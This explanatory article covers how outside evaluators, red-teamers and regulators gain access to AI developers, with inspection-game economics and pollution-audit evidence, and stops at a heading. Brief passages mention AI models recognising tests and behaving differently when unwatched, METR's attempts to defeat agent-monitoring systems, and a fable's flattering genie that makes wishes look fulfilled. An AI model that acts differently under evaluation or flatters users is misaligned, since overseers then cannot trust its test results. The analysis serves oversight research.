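# Outside access to AI developers: how evaluators, red-teamers and regulators get it, and what it does to safety practice

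## What counts as outside access to an AI developer, and when is it predictable?

Outside access to an AI developer is the ability of people who do not work for the company to examine its models and records and question its staff. The companies behind the most capable AI models publish only part of what they know about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the usual reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who want to know how dangerous a model is, or how carefully its developer handles it, therefore depend on what the developer agrees to show them. Within some legal limits, developers decide who gets access, how much and for how long.

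A university researcher can open an ordinary account with a developer and use a model through its API (application programming interface), the connection through which outside software sends a model queries and receives its outputs. She can find out how the model answers, as any paying customer can. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, have broader access at Anthropic. By October 2026 the company had given them office space, company hardware and a view of its internal systems that roughly matches what its own risk-assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* specifies that the hardware includes work laptops. The six don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the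 models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, so they can also ask what the company knows about its models.

### Who looks, and for what

The researcher and the METR team are both external evaluators, meaning any person or body outside the developer that examines its models or safety practices. Evaluators differ in their positions and in what they want to learn.

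A contracted evaluator works under an agreement with the developer, often on a new model in the weeks before release. Most of this work examines the model itself, including whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it does things nobody asked of it. Other evaluations assess the company's own safety protocols, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. An embedded evaluator is a contracted evaluator who works inside the developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing them, and speak to employees directly.

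A red-teamer deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find failures so they can be fixed. Many red-teamers work under contract, but independent ones do not, and they usually start with the same kind of account as a customer. They test only whether a patient person can get the model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from evaluation and verification. It uses "evaluation" for anything that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence that ends in an assurance that the company's claims are accurate or that it meets a stated standard. An evaluator can therefore just report how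 many questions a model got right, while an auditor has to check the company's claims or conduct against something, such as a promise to test every model for biological risk before release.

A regulator is a government body that uses legal powers to check whether a company obeys the law. UA.News reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, because regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR also works on site, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the bank inspectors' authority to stay without the company's consent.

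One organisation can fill several of these roles. In 2026 METR published summaries of pre-release tests of models, reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and accounts of two three-week attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

All these people examine safety practice, meaning whatever a developer does to find and reduce risk: testing, safeguards, release decisions, incident handling and documentation. Safeguards are measures that prevent a model from causing harm or catch the harm early. For example, a developer may filter a model's inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of misuse, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond the products on sale, at information security, how the company makes safety decisions, and the AI systems it uses only internally, since a model that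 no customer uses can still do harm.

System cards and risk reports come up often. A system card accompanies a new model and usually mentions test results, sometimes with little detail about how the testers obtained them. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. When METR reviewed one that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it sorted the public evidence into categories, including capability test results, an audit of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend), trials on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, observations of models already in use, and information about safeguards.

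### What an outsider can see

The vocabulary for depth of access comes from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only write inputs and read outputs. She might ask for a poison recipe in two hundred different wordings and count how often the model complies. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. These can show that the model came close to complying with a request it refused.

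White-box access lets an evaluator examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) and its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). She can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. For example, she could train it to stop refusing requests and then test for dangerous knowledge that the refusals had hidden. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise called de facto white-box access, which addresses the developer's fear of theft by letting the evaluator run any procedure on the model without being able to copy the weights.

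Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds a model: training data, code, documents, incident records and staff. An evaluator with access to the training data could search it to find out whether the model was trained on the questions in a safety test.

Outside-the-box access is a different kind of access from the other three, not a level above them. An evaluator can have a model's complete weights without knowing how the company trained it, or read every internal memo without ever querying the model. According to Casper and colleagues' summary of the techniques each kind of access permits, white-box access alone does not allow an evaluator to assess the training data or the developer's methods.

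Real offers tend to combine several kinds of access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what its outside assessors may receive, depending on need: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the responsible researchers and engineers. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. An evaluator with several checkpoints can look for the stage at which an unwanted behavior first appeared.

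Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, pair outside researchers and civil society with black-box access, trusted third-party auditors with grey-box access, and regulators with grey-box or white-box access. This division is probably too simple for the most advanced models, because Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Public information about access is also limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a detailed classification of access levels, but warns that it rests on public information and may not match what companies provide. An evaluator's job title is therefore a poor guide to the access they had. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the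 auditors had.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

People who ask for predictable access may want either reliable access or foreseeable checks. Evaluators want reliable access, where the parties fix the scope, timing and terms beforehand and the developer cannot withdraw it at will. Developers find it convenient to face foreseeable checks, whose timing or content they know in advance and can prepare for. In an unannounced check, the developer has agreed to be checked but does not know when, or does not know what the person will look at.

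Either property can occur without the other.

| | The developer can foresee the check | The developer cannot foresee the check |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator can count on access** | A contract guarantees an evaluator twenty working days with every new model before release, using a list of tests that both sides have seen. | A resident team has a firm right to read any incident record for a year, and chooses the records on the day. |
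| **The evaluator cannot count on access** | SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agrees with OpenAI on five working days with a new model and gets four. | A developer invites researchers to attack its public model whenever and however they like, and keeps the right to close their accounts. |

SecureBio's case is real, and NPR reports it; the rest are illustrations.

The two questions need separate answers because solving one problem can make the other worse. If a developer promises evaluators the same three weeks before every launch, with the same tests, the evaluators know what access they will get, but the company can tune its model to the tests. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the contents of a black-box test can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen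 emissions scandal as a precedent for gaming tests. An outsider who tells nobody what she is testing avoids this problem, but she has no claim to access if the developer shuts her out.

The parties can avoid this trade-off, at least on paper, by agreeing on the evaluator's right to inspect but leaving open where she will look. A review can also be predictable in its timing but not its content, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues favour a mixture of periodic deep assessments, reviews that follow events such as a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring. A developer chooses its own release dates, so it can anticipate a release review months ahead, but it can't predict when an incident will prompt one. Under continuous monitoring, it knows that it is always being observed but not which change will draw attention.

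Some advance knowledge is harmless and even necessary, because a company that doesn't know what standard it must meet has little chance of meeting it. An evaluator can reasonably withhold the particular questions it will ask, which records it will check, or the dates.

Neither meaning covers the possibility that the model itself will recognise a test and behave differently, which an unannounced visit to the company does not by itself prevent. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe no one is watching.

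### How access fails

The reliability of access is also separate from its depth. A researcher can plan around shallow access through an API that the developer guarantees for two years, but not around deep access from a desk in the developer's office if the developer can withdraw it at short notice.

Access fails most obviously when a developer refuses it, or agrees to it but keeps the relevant part closed. Evaluators can do little about this without legal backing. NPR reports that no law yet requires developers to bring in third-party evaluators, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers do so.

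Outside access can come too late to affect a release. Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which evaluators test, developers fix, and evaluators test again before the company decides on a release. An evaluator who gets access after that decision can still describe the model, and her findings may prompt a later repair, but they come too late to delay the launch.

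Access can also start on time but end too soon. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test it. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, puts the time evaluators often need at twenty business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power."

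Terms can also change while an evaluator is planning a study. Many agreements give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove stated kinds of information from an evaluator's report before publication. The breadth of that right determines how useful the report will be to others. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October 2026. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. An evaluator planning a study that week could not have been sure what she could publish, whichever account was more accurate.

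Independent red-teamers risk having their accounts banned. They ask for things that the developer forbids, so a careful researcher can look like a criminal to the company. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that researchers who test in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, provided that the researchers they protect follow established good practice.

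Finally, the model may change or disappear in the middle of a study. Developers adjust their models and the software around them all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A change during an experiment can leave a researcher with answers from two different models, and if the developer retires the model, nobody can repeat the work. A developer can prevent these problems by storing a checkpoint and promising to keep it available. Without such a promise, a researcher who has only the API may not learn that anything changed.

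## Why would outside checks change what a developer does?

When a developer turns an evaluator away or cuts an evaluation short, outsiders are less likely to find what is wrong with its models. This lower chance of discovery changes the developer's conduct only if the developer has something to lose from what they find. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of such decisions in 1968, arguing that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applied similar reasoning to audits inside organisations such as hospitals and banks. The reasoning also applies to AI developers, but it has to account for their often being able to keep inspectors out.

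### What a lapse has to cost

Suppose an AI company employs a team to read the alerts from its misuse monitoring, at a cost of c a year. It could drop the team and save the money. If an outsider then discovers the gap, the company suffers a loss L, perhaps from departing customers, a postponed launch or a fine. Before that can happen the company has to grant access, which it does with chance a. An evaluator with access has to check this particular safeguard (chance q), and the check has to find the lapse (chance d). A company that thinks only about money keeps the team when

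a × q × d × L > c

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Suppose the team costs $2m a year, the loss from discovery is $20m, and there is an even chance of a check (q = 0.5) that finds a lapse 40% of the time (d = 0.4). If the company always grants access, the expected loss from dropping the team is 0.5 × 0.4 × $20m = $4m, twice what the team costs, so keeping it saves money. If the company grants access only 40% of the time, the expected loss falls to $1.6m, which is less than the team costs. The expected loss equals the cost of the team when the company grants access half the time (a = 0.5).

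Because the terms are multiplied together, a better test or a bigger loss can make up for weak access. At a = 0.4, the team is worth keeping again once L passes $25m. But L is probably the hardest of the four to raise. When a check is voluntary, usually nobody fines the company for failing it, so the loss has to come from customers, investors and officials who hear about the result. L also covers only the company's own loss, and a lapse in misuse monitoring may mostly harm other people.

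Suppose the company now learns that any check will take place in June. It can employ the team for June alone, at a cost of about $0.17m, and avoid the loss. If the check is instead equally likely to fall in any month, employing the team for only one month leaves the company with eleven-twelfths of the $4m expected loss. Including the team's pay, the total expected cost is about $3.8m, against $2m for keeping the team all year. Each extra month of cover costs $0.17m and removes $0.33m of expected loss, so the company covers all twelve.

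The June trick works only with safeguards that a company can switch on and off, and only against a check that covers just the present. An evaluator who arrives in June but can read the alert logs since January will see that nobody responded to alerts for five months. Outside-the-box access to records can therefore partly replace surprise. Advance knowledge of a test's content lowers d instead. Once a company can tune its model to the questions, d falls towards zero whatever the date of the test.

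The formula also assumes that refusals are random, but a company often knows whether it has something to hide. Once a check is due, a company without the team faces an expected loss of d × L = $8m if it lets the evaluator in, so it does better to refuse unless refusing costs more than $8m. A company that has kept its team has much less reason to refuse. Even if evaluators get access 90% of the time, the other 10% might include every company with something to hide.

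The cost of refusing a check can deter a deliberate lapse even if it is less than $8m. A company planning the year ahead expects a check with probability one half, so if it plans to drop the team and refuse any check, its expected cost is half that of a refusal. This is cheaper than paying $2m only if a refusal costs less than $4m. If a refusal costs between $4m and $8m, the company would not plan to lapse, but it would still refuse a check if it discovered an accidental lapse. The cost depends largely on whether outsiders notice the refusal. A refusal is a visible breach if a published contract fixes the evaluator's access, but a company that grants access case by case can pass it off as a scheduling problem.

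### When the evaluator adapts as well

All this takes q as given. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that a driver who only asks how likely the police are to catch him speeding commits what the political scientist George Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. He treats a contest with an opponent who reacts to him as a gamble with fixed odds. Evaluators also react, and because they have few staff, it makes sense for them to look where they expect to find problems.

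The inspection game models the choices of both the developer and the evaluator. This example keeps the figures above, assumes full access, and adds an evaluator who acts for the public. A check costs her $0.4m. An undiscovered lapse does the public $5m of harm, which she counts as her own loss. Finding the lapse prevents the harm, but a check misses 60% of lapses, so a lapse still does $3m of harm on average when she checks. The table gives each side's expected result in millions of dollars.

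| | Evaluator checks | Evaluator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps the safeguard** | Developer −2, evaluator −0.4 | Developer −2, evaluator 0 |
| **Developer drops the safeguard** | Developer −8, evaluator −3.4 | Developer 0, evaluator −5 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer keeps the safeguard, the evaluator saves money by not checking. If she doesn't check, the developer drops the safeguard, so she starts checking again and the developer restores it. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing just its own strategy, both sides choose at random.

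Let x be the chance that the developer lapses and y the chance that the evaluator checks. The developer will randomise only if its two options cost the same, which means y × $8m = $2m, so y = 25%. The evaluator will randomise only if the $0.4m she spends on a check equals the expected harm it prevents, x × 0.4 × $5m, so x = 20%. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's general form, the violation rate is k/r, where k is the inspector's cost and r is her reward for a successful inspection, and the inspection rate is g/p, where g is the violator's gain and p is the penalty.

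Each side's rate depends entirely on the other side's costs and gains, which produces the "paradox of penalties". If L doubles to $40m, a check costs a lapsed developer $16m in expectation, so y falls to 12.5%. The lapse rate stays at 20%, because the equation for x doesn't include L. A heavier penalty deters developers at first, but evaluators then find fewer lapses and check less often, until a lapse is as tempting as before. A cheaper check does lower x. If a standing agreement removed the need to negotiate each check and halved the evaluator's cost to $0.2m, the lapse rate would fall to 10%.

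*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in AI training. When one model answers questions and another audits the answers, stronger penalties deter bad answers but also weaken the incentive to audit.

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the paradox depends on assuming populations so large that chance averages out. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy peers with better results, and ran each setting 100,000 times. Random fluctuations eventually wiped out one behaviour or another. Violators usually died out when the penalty was either very high or barely larger than the gain from violating, and survived most often when it was in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering again.

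The simulation is weak evidence for relying on large fines against AI developers. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they can reason about an evaluator's next move rather than copy a random peer as in the simulation. A behaviour that dies out in the simulation also cannot return, because nobody is left to copy, whereas a real company can always think of the shortcut again.

### Committing to a rate

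The evaluator's problem is that she decides each time whether a check is worth the money. Suppose she could commit in advance to a check rate of 26%, just above the 25% threshold, and the developer believed her. Dropping the safeguard would cost the developer an expected 0.26 × $8m = $2.08m and save it $2m, so it would always keep the safeguard. The evaluator would spend about $0.1m a year on checks that find nothing, compared with an expected loss of $1m in the equilibrium without commitment. Higher penalties would also become useful again, because raising L to $40m would lower the rate she needs to just above 12.5%.

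In a Stackelberg commitment, a leader announces a strategy and sticks to it, and a follower responds. In 1966 Michael Maschler applied this idea to an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) extended Maschler's analysis to an inspectee that may violate several times, with a different reward each time. The inspector decides whether to visit by using a random device, such as a roulette wheel, whose odds the inspectee can verify. She visits with the same probability as in the game without commitment, but the inspectee now obeys for as long as any visits remain. Once they run out, it violates in each remaining period until it has nothing more to gain.

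Suppose an inspector can make one visit in four quarters, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. By von Stengel's formula, she visits in the first quarter with probability 1/5, in the second with probability 1/4 if she has not come yet, in the third with probability 1/3 if she still has not come, and otherwise in the last. The inspectee complies until the visit. But the visit comes before the last quarter 60% of the time, and the inspectee can then break the rules undetected for the rest of the year.

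If a contract promises an evaluator exactly one surprise visit a year, the developer knows it is safe for the rest of the year once that visit is over. One remedy is to decide at random each month whether to visit, regardless of earlier visits, so that the developer never knows it is safe. In the running example, a 2.1% chance of a visit each month is just enough to make a lapse unprofitable.

Blocki and colleagues studied commitment by an auditor with many possible targets, such as a hospital whose employees may snoop in patients' records. The hospital can't audit every time someone opens a record, so it commits to a probability of auditing each one and to a level of punishment. The employee then picks the violation that benefits them most under those odds. The hospital does better this way than in any equilibrium without commitment. The largest possible fine isn't automatically the best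 one in this model, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. The researchers also see publishing the audit policy as sound security practice, since a policy, like a good cipher, should work even when the adversary knows it.

Unlike the hospital, an external evaluator doesn't set the punishment, and she can carry out checks at the rate she announced only if the developer reliably lets her in. If it lets her in 40% of the time, she has to attempt checks at a rate above 62.5% to reach the 25% that deters, and even that assumes the refusals are random.

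An auditor can safely publish the odds that a report will be audited, but has to keep the resulting dates secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a compliance figure twice a year for six years and an auditor that checks a few of the twelve reports. One simulated firm inflated its figure by five percentage points, but only when it knew that no audit was due, and the auditor never caught it in 30 runs. Drawing four audit dates at random made no difference if the firm could see them. When the auditor kept those dates private, it caught both a firm that inflated every report and a firm that guessed at the schedule, in all 30 runs.

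A firm that based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 widened the margin of error enough for the same inflation to pass as noise, which could have fooled even an auditor who checked every round. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this firm at the first audit, though the rule would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to report. Adding audits after a suspicious result limited the damage from a firm that inflated steadily, but it did nothing against the firm that knew the basic schedule, because the auditor never saw anything suspicious.

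Burnat and Davidson specify no payoffs, so their simulation cannot show that a firm would choose any of these tricks. The data are also synthetic, and the auditor knows the true figure whenever it checks, though real evaluators of AI systems rarely know it.

### What the inspector gains from deterrence

The evaluator in the running example has a reason to deter lapses, because she counts undiscovered ones as her own loss. If she earned money only for the lapses she caught, committing to a rate of checks would not appeal to her, because a rate that ended all lapses would also end her income.

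*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem for AI. It starts from a proposal called regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private firms to check them. These firms, called private regulators in the preprint, do the work of auditors, the word used in the title of the journal version (Bova, 2024).

In the model, companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Auditors choose whether to invest in good detection methods. A good auditor detects an unsafe company with probability 0.6 and pays one unit more than a bad auditor, who detects nothing. An unsafe company that gets caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to skip safety work, so they can choose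 to be safe only when their auditor is good.

If the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a good auditor that deters companies from being unsafe earns nothing. It has still spent one unit on being good, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to operating unsafely. A "vigilant incentive" instead pays every auditor and takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good auditor whose companies are safe gains 0.2, while a bad auditor whose companies are unsafe loses the payment and ends up with zero. If bad auditors detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor.

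Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that imitate successful peers. Bounties had almost no effect. Vigilant payments led many auditors to invest and made companies safer where the risk justified the delay, although some auditors grew complacent after a stretch of good behaviour. The payments also slowed some companies whose risks did not justify the delay. A government inspectorate with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour but slowed far more of those companies. As an illustration, Bova and colleagues guessed that for the language models of 2023, the drawbacks of checks would outweigh the benefits in most cases. Counting large harms to people outside the companies made the scheme look much better.

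The clawback is probably the weakest part of the proposal. To take a payment back, the government has to learn independently that an auditor missed something, and it hires auditors partly because it struggles to find such problems itself. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need strong monitoring of their own, and that nobody knows in advance what detection rate real auditors would reach. They discuss regulatory capture, in which companies reward auditors for approving their systems, but do not model it. They also make the checks compulsory, which amounts to setting a at 1, so their results don't cover a developer that can refuse an audit.

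Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system would create the same troubling incentive as cash bounties if auditors won future work by exposing unsafe companies. They also expect companies to pay more for an auditor likely to judge them favourably, so auditors who depend on developers for their fees face the opposite temptation.

### Effects that do not depend on getting caught

Outside specialists can tell a developer about dangerous capabilities it didn't know its model had. Penalties can deter lapses that a company knows about and would rather hide, but they can't make it fix a flaw it hasn't noticed. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists shared safety expertise among the benefits of external audits, and adds that overlapping audits are more likely to catch a risk before it does harm.

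To supply new information of this kind, an evaluator needs access early enough and deep enough to find something, and she will prepare better if she can rely on getting that access. She doesn't need to surprise the developer, because a developer that wants the answer has good reason to help set up the test. If the developer would rather not know, it is likely to refuse the test or give it too few resources, and the evaluator again faces the problem of deterrence.

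Surprise matters even less when evaluators help a developer fix problems. Evaluators must know they can return after the fix, or nobody outside the company can tell whether it worked. Engineers also have to speak openly about what went wrong, which people do less readily with an adversary. Bova and colleagues give this as another reason to avoid bounties, since paying auditors for each problem they catch would set auditors and companies against each other.

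They also point out that many advocates of AI safety work inside AI companies. Those employees can cite outside findings, which managers may find harder to dismiss as one team's opinion. A scheduled evaluation also gives them a deadline they can use to ask for time and money before launch. For this purpose, a foreseeable check may even be better than an unannounced one. But the access has to be reliable, because employees gain little leverage from a review their managers can cancel. None of the models above includes a company with internal disagreements, so this argument is plausible but not backed by a worked-out theory.

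A company can benefit from a reputation for good practice, as well as suffer from a bad one. Bova and colleagues suggest that an AI company might struggle to win users' trust if a rival could demonstrate a more relevant and reliable evaluation. Governments that buy AI systems, or are deciding how strictly to regulate them, have similar reasons to care about evaluations.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) examines whether users would move to the more careful product. Villagers choose between two genies, which stand for two AI agents. One wants thanks and makes every wish look fulfilled. The other checks each wish for harm before granting, modifying or refusing it, which makes it less convenient to use. Lewis-Sandy assumes that villagers can tell in hindsight when a wish went wrong, that they talk to one another, that their shared memory of harm only grows, and that their common resources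 only shrink.

If the villagers' readiness to heed one another's experience also follows certain long-tailed distributions, the careful genie almost always takes over once adoption passes a critical level. Below that level, the village drifts back to the flattering genie. The village must also have few enough independent voices for the change to finish before the village's resources run out.

The village cannot reverse a takeover, so it can still end badly if the genie's audit weighs harms very differently from the way the villagers do, or overlooks harms that arrive late. The model is only distant evidence about outside checks, since the agent audits itself and no developer decides whether to let anyone in. It is relevant to reputation mainly through its assumptions. Users have to notice harm and hear about other people's experience before they can reward the safer product, which may not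 happen when harms are rare or delayed. A published outside evaluation could inform them sooner.

Readers also have to be able to trust published findings. Apollo Research warns that audits can create false confidence, let companies pass off poor practice as safe, and encourage them to prepare for the audit instead of the risk. For reputation to influence developers, evaluators therefore need reliable access, so that they can report on every company and readers notice when a report is missing. Some checks also need to be unannounced, because a good result on a test the company expected may reflect only good preparation. Apollo Research doubts that publishing findings is enough, and argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to ensure that safety improves.

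## What have announced and unannounced inspections done in other industries?

Other industries have been inspected for much longer than AI has, and economists have used them to test parts of the theory. The most useful studies measure firms' behavior without relying on inspectors' reports.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year, from an auditor they choose and pay. The state regulator can close a plant that submits no audit and disqualify an auditor who files false figures. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the readings properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

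For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these terms for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work, from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit, to re-measure a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate.

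The plants still knew the audit dates in advance, so they could clean up for the day. The surprise re-measurements were meant to check the auditors. After the first year the regulator saw only summaries of these re-measurements, so it could not use them to penalise particular plants.

Auditors still working under the old terms reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% of readings at these plants were above the limit. Across all pollutants, the new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so better recruits cannot explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new terms, with auditors putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with the engineers' 14%.

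About six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit.) A few extreme readings account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped them, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had reasons to think the readings were genuine.

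Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. As the deterrence formula predicts, honest reports changed plants' conduct where discovery led to severe penalties.

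Each year around 30% of the plants filed no audit, and the new terms did not change that. The fall in pollution was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among plants that did file. Duflo and colleagues read this as a sign that, under the old terms, especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. This kind of selective refusal makes voluntary checks hard to interpret.

The experiment cannot show which of the new terms mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so the pay probably had a separate effect. The trial was also short, at two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who re-measured the pollution might in time start colluding with the auditors.

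### Random visits and chosen ones

Sending the regulator's own inspectors more often achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, run in Gujarat at the same time, which doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

In a 2014 working-paper version of their study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution rules. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those emitting five times the legal standard.

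Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator ordinarily focuses on the plants it expects to be dirtiest, which may get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants get fewer than one. Inspectors kept this discretion during the experiment, and only the added visits were assigned at random. Those visits mostly went to plants where there was little to punish. In the working paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

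The 2018 version includes a simulation based on the experiment. In it, visits assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

The result qualifies the case for random inspections. Random selection stops firms from predicting visits, which matters when firms are similar or the inspector knows nothing about them. When a few firms do most of the harm and the inspector has some idea which ones, purely random selection wastes visits on firms that do little harm. An inspector can choose which firms to visit and still not tell them when she is coming.

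### A published schedule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether a county's air is clean enough partly from filters at monitoring stations. A technician must collect each filter by hand, so many stations have sampled only one day in six to save money. The EPA posted the sampling dates online every year. A county that fails the standard faces tougher permits for its factories and may lose federal money for roads, so local officials and companies both have a reason to care about those dates.

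Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure air pollution on days when monitoring stations were not sampling. Near 1,193 stations that sampled one day in six, particle pollution averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Stations that sampled every day showed no such gap. When a station closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the former sampling days.

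The gap between sampling days and other days depended on a county's recent air quality. It was over 7% if the county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero if its air had recently been good. Polluters seem to have cut emissions on sampling days without raising them on other days. The schedule therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, at times when a bad reading would have hurt the county.

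Zou doubts that factories managed this by themselves, since they rarely see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them, and were 10% more likely to issue a warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on a day when the filters were running. But the wish to avoid a bad reading influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so warnings are probably a small part of the explanation.

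More frequent sampling might be a remedy. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, at stations that sampled one day in three. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) makes this less certain. It found that from 2014 to 2020 pollution was about 9% higher on days when one-day-in-three stations were off, and its results for one-day-in-six stations were inconclusive. The two studies used different measures of pollution and covered different years. Both found worse air at some stations on days when they weren't sampling, but their results differ on which schedules are easy to game.

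The EPA Office of Inspector General also found that pollution was about 4% higher on days when monitoring stations that were supposed to run daily were off. State and local agencies operate the stations and can schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The inspectors found no proof that any agency had done this on purpose, but they found that the EPA would struggle to detect it. In a 2024 audit of one Californian agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points, while the agency's fine-particle monitoring alone would produce an estimated 446,004 over three years. Keeping the monitoring schedule secret doesn't solve this problem, because the agencies have an interest in the results and control when the stations run.

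Giving companies live monitoring data can undermine monitoring more than telling them the schedule in advance. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to time its emissions. Oklahoma gave the same company similar data, then withdrew it after an allegation that a firm was changing its operations to stay under the limit.

The EPA stopped posting its sampling calendar in December 2024. It also told the inspectors that its own analyses did not support their findings, but did not share those analyses.

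### Surprise visits to hospitals

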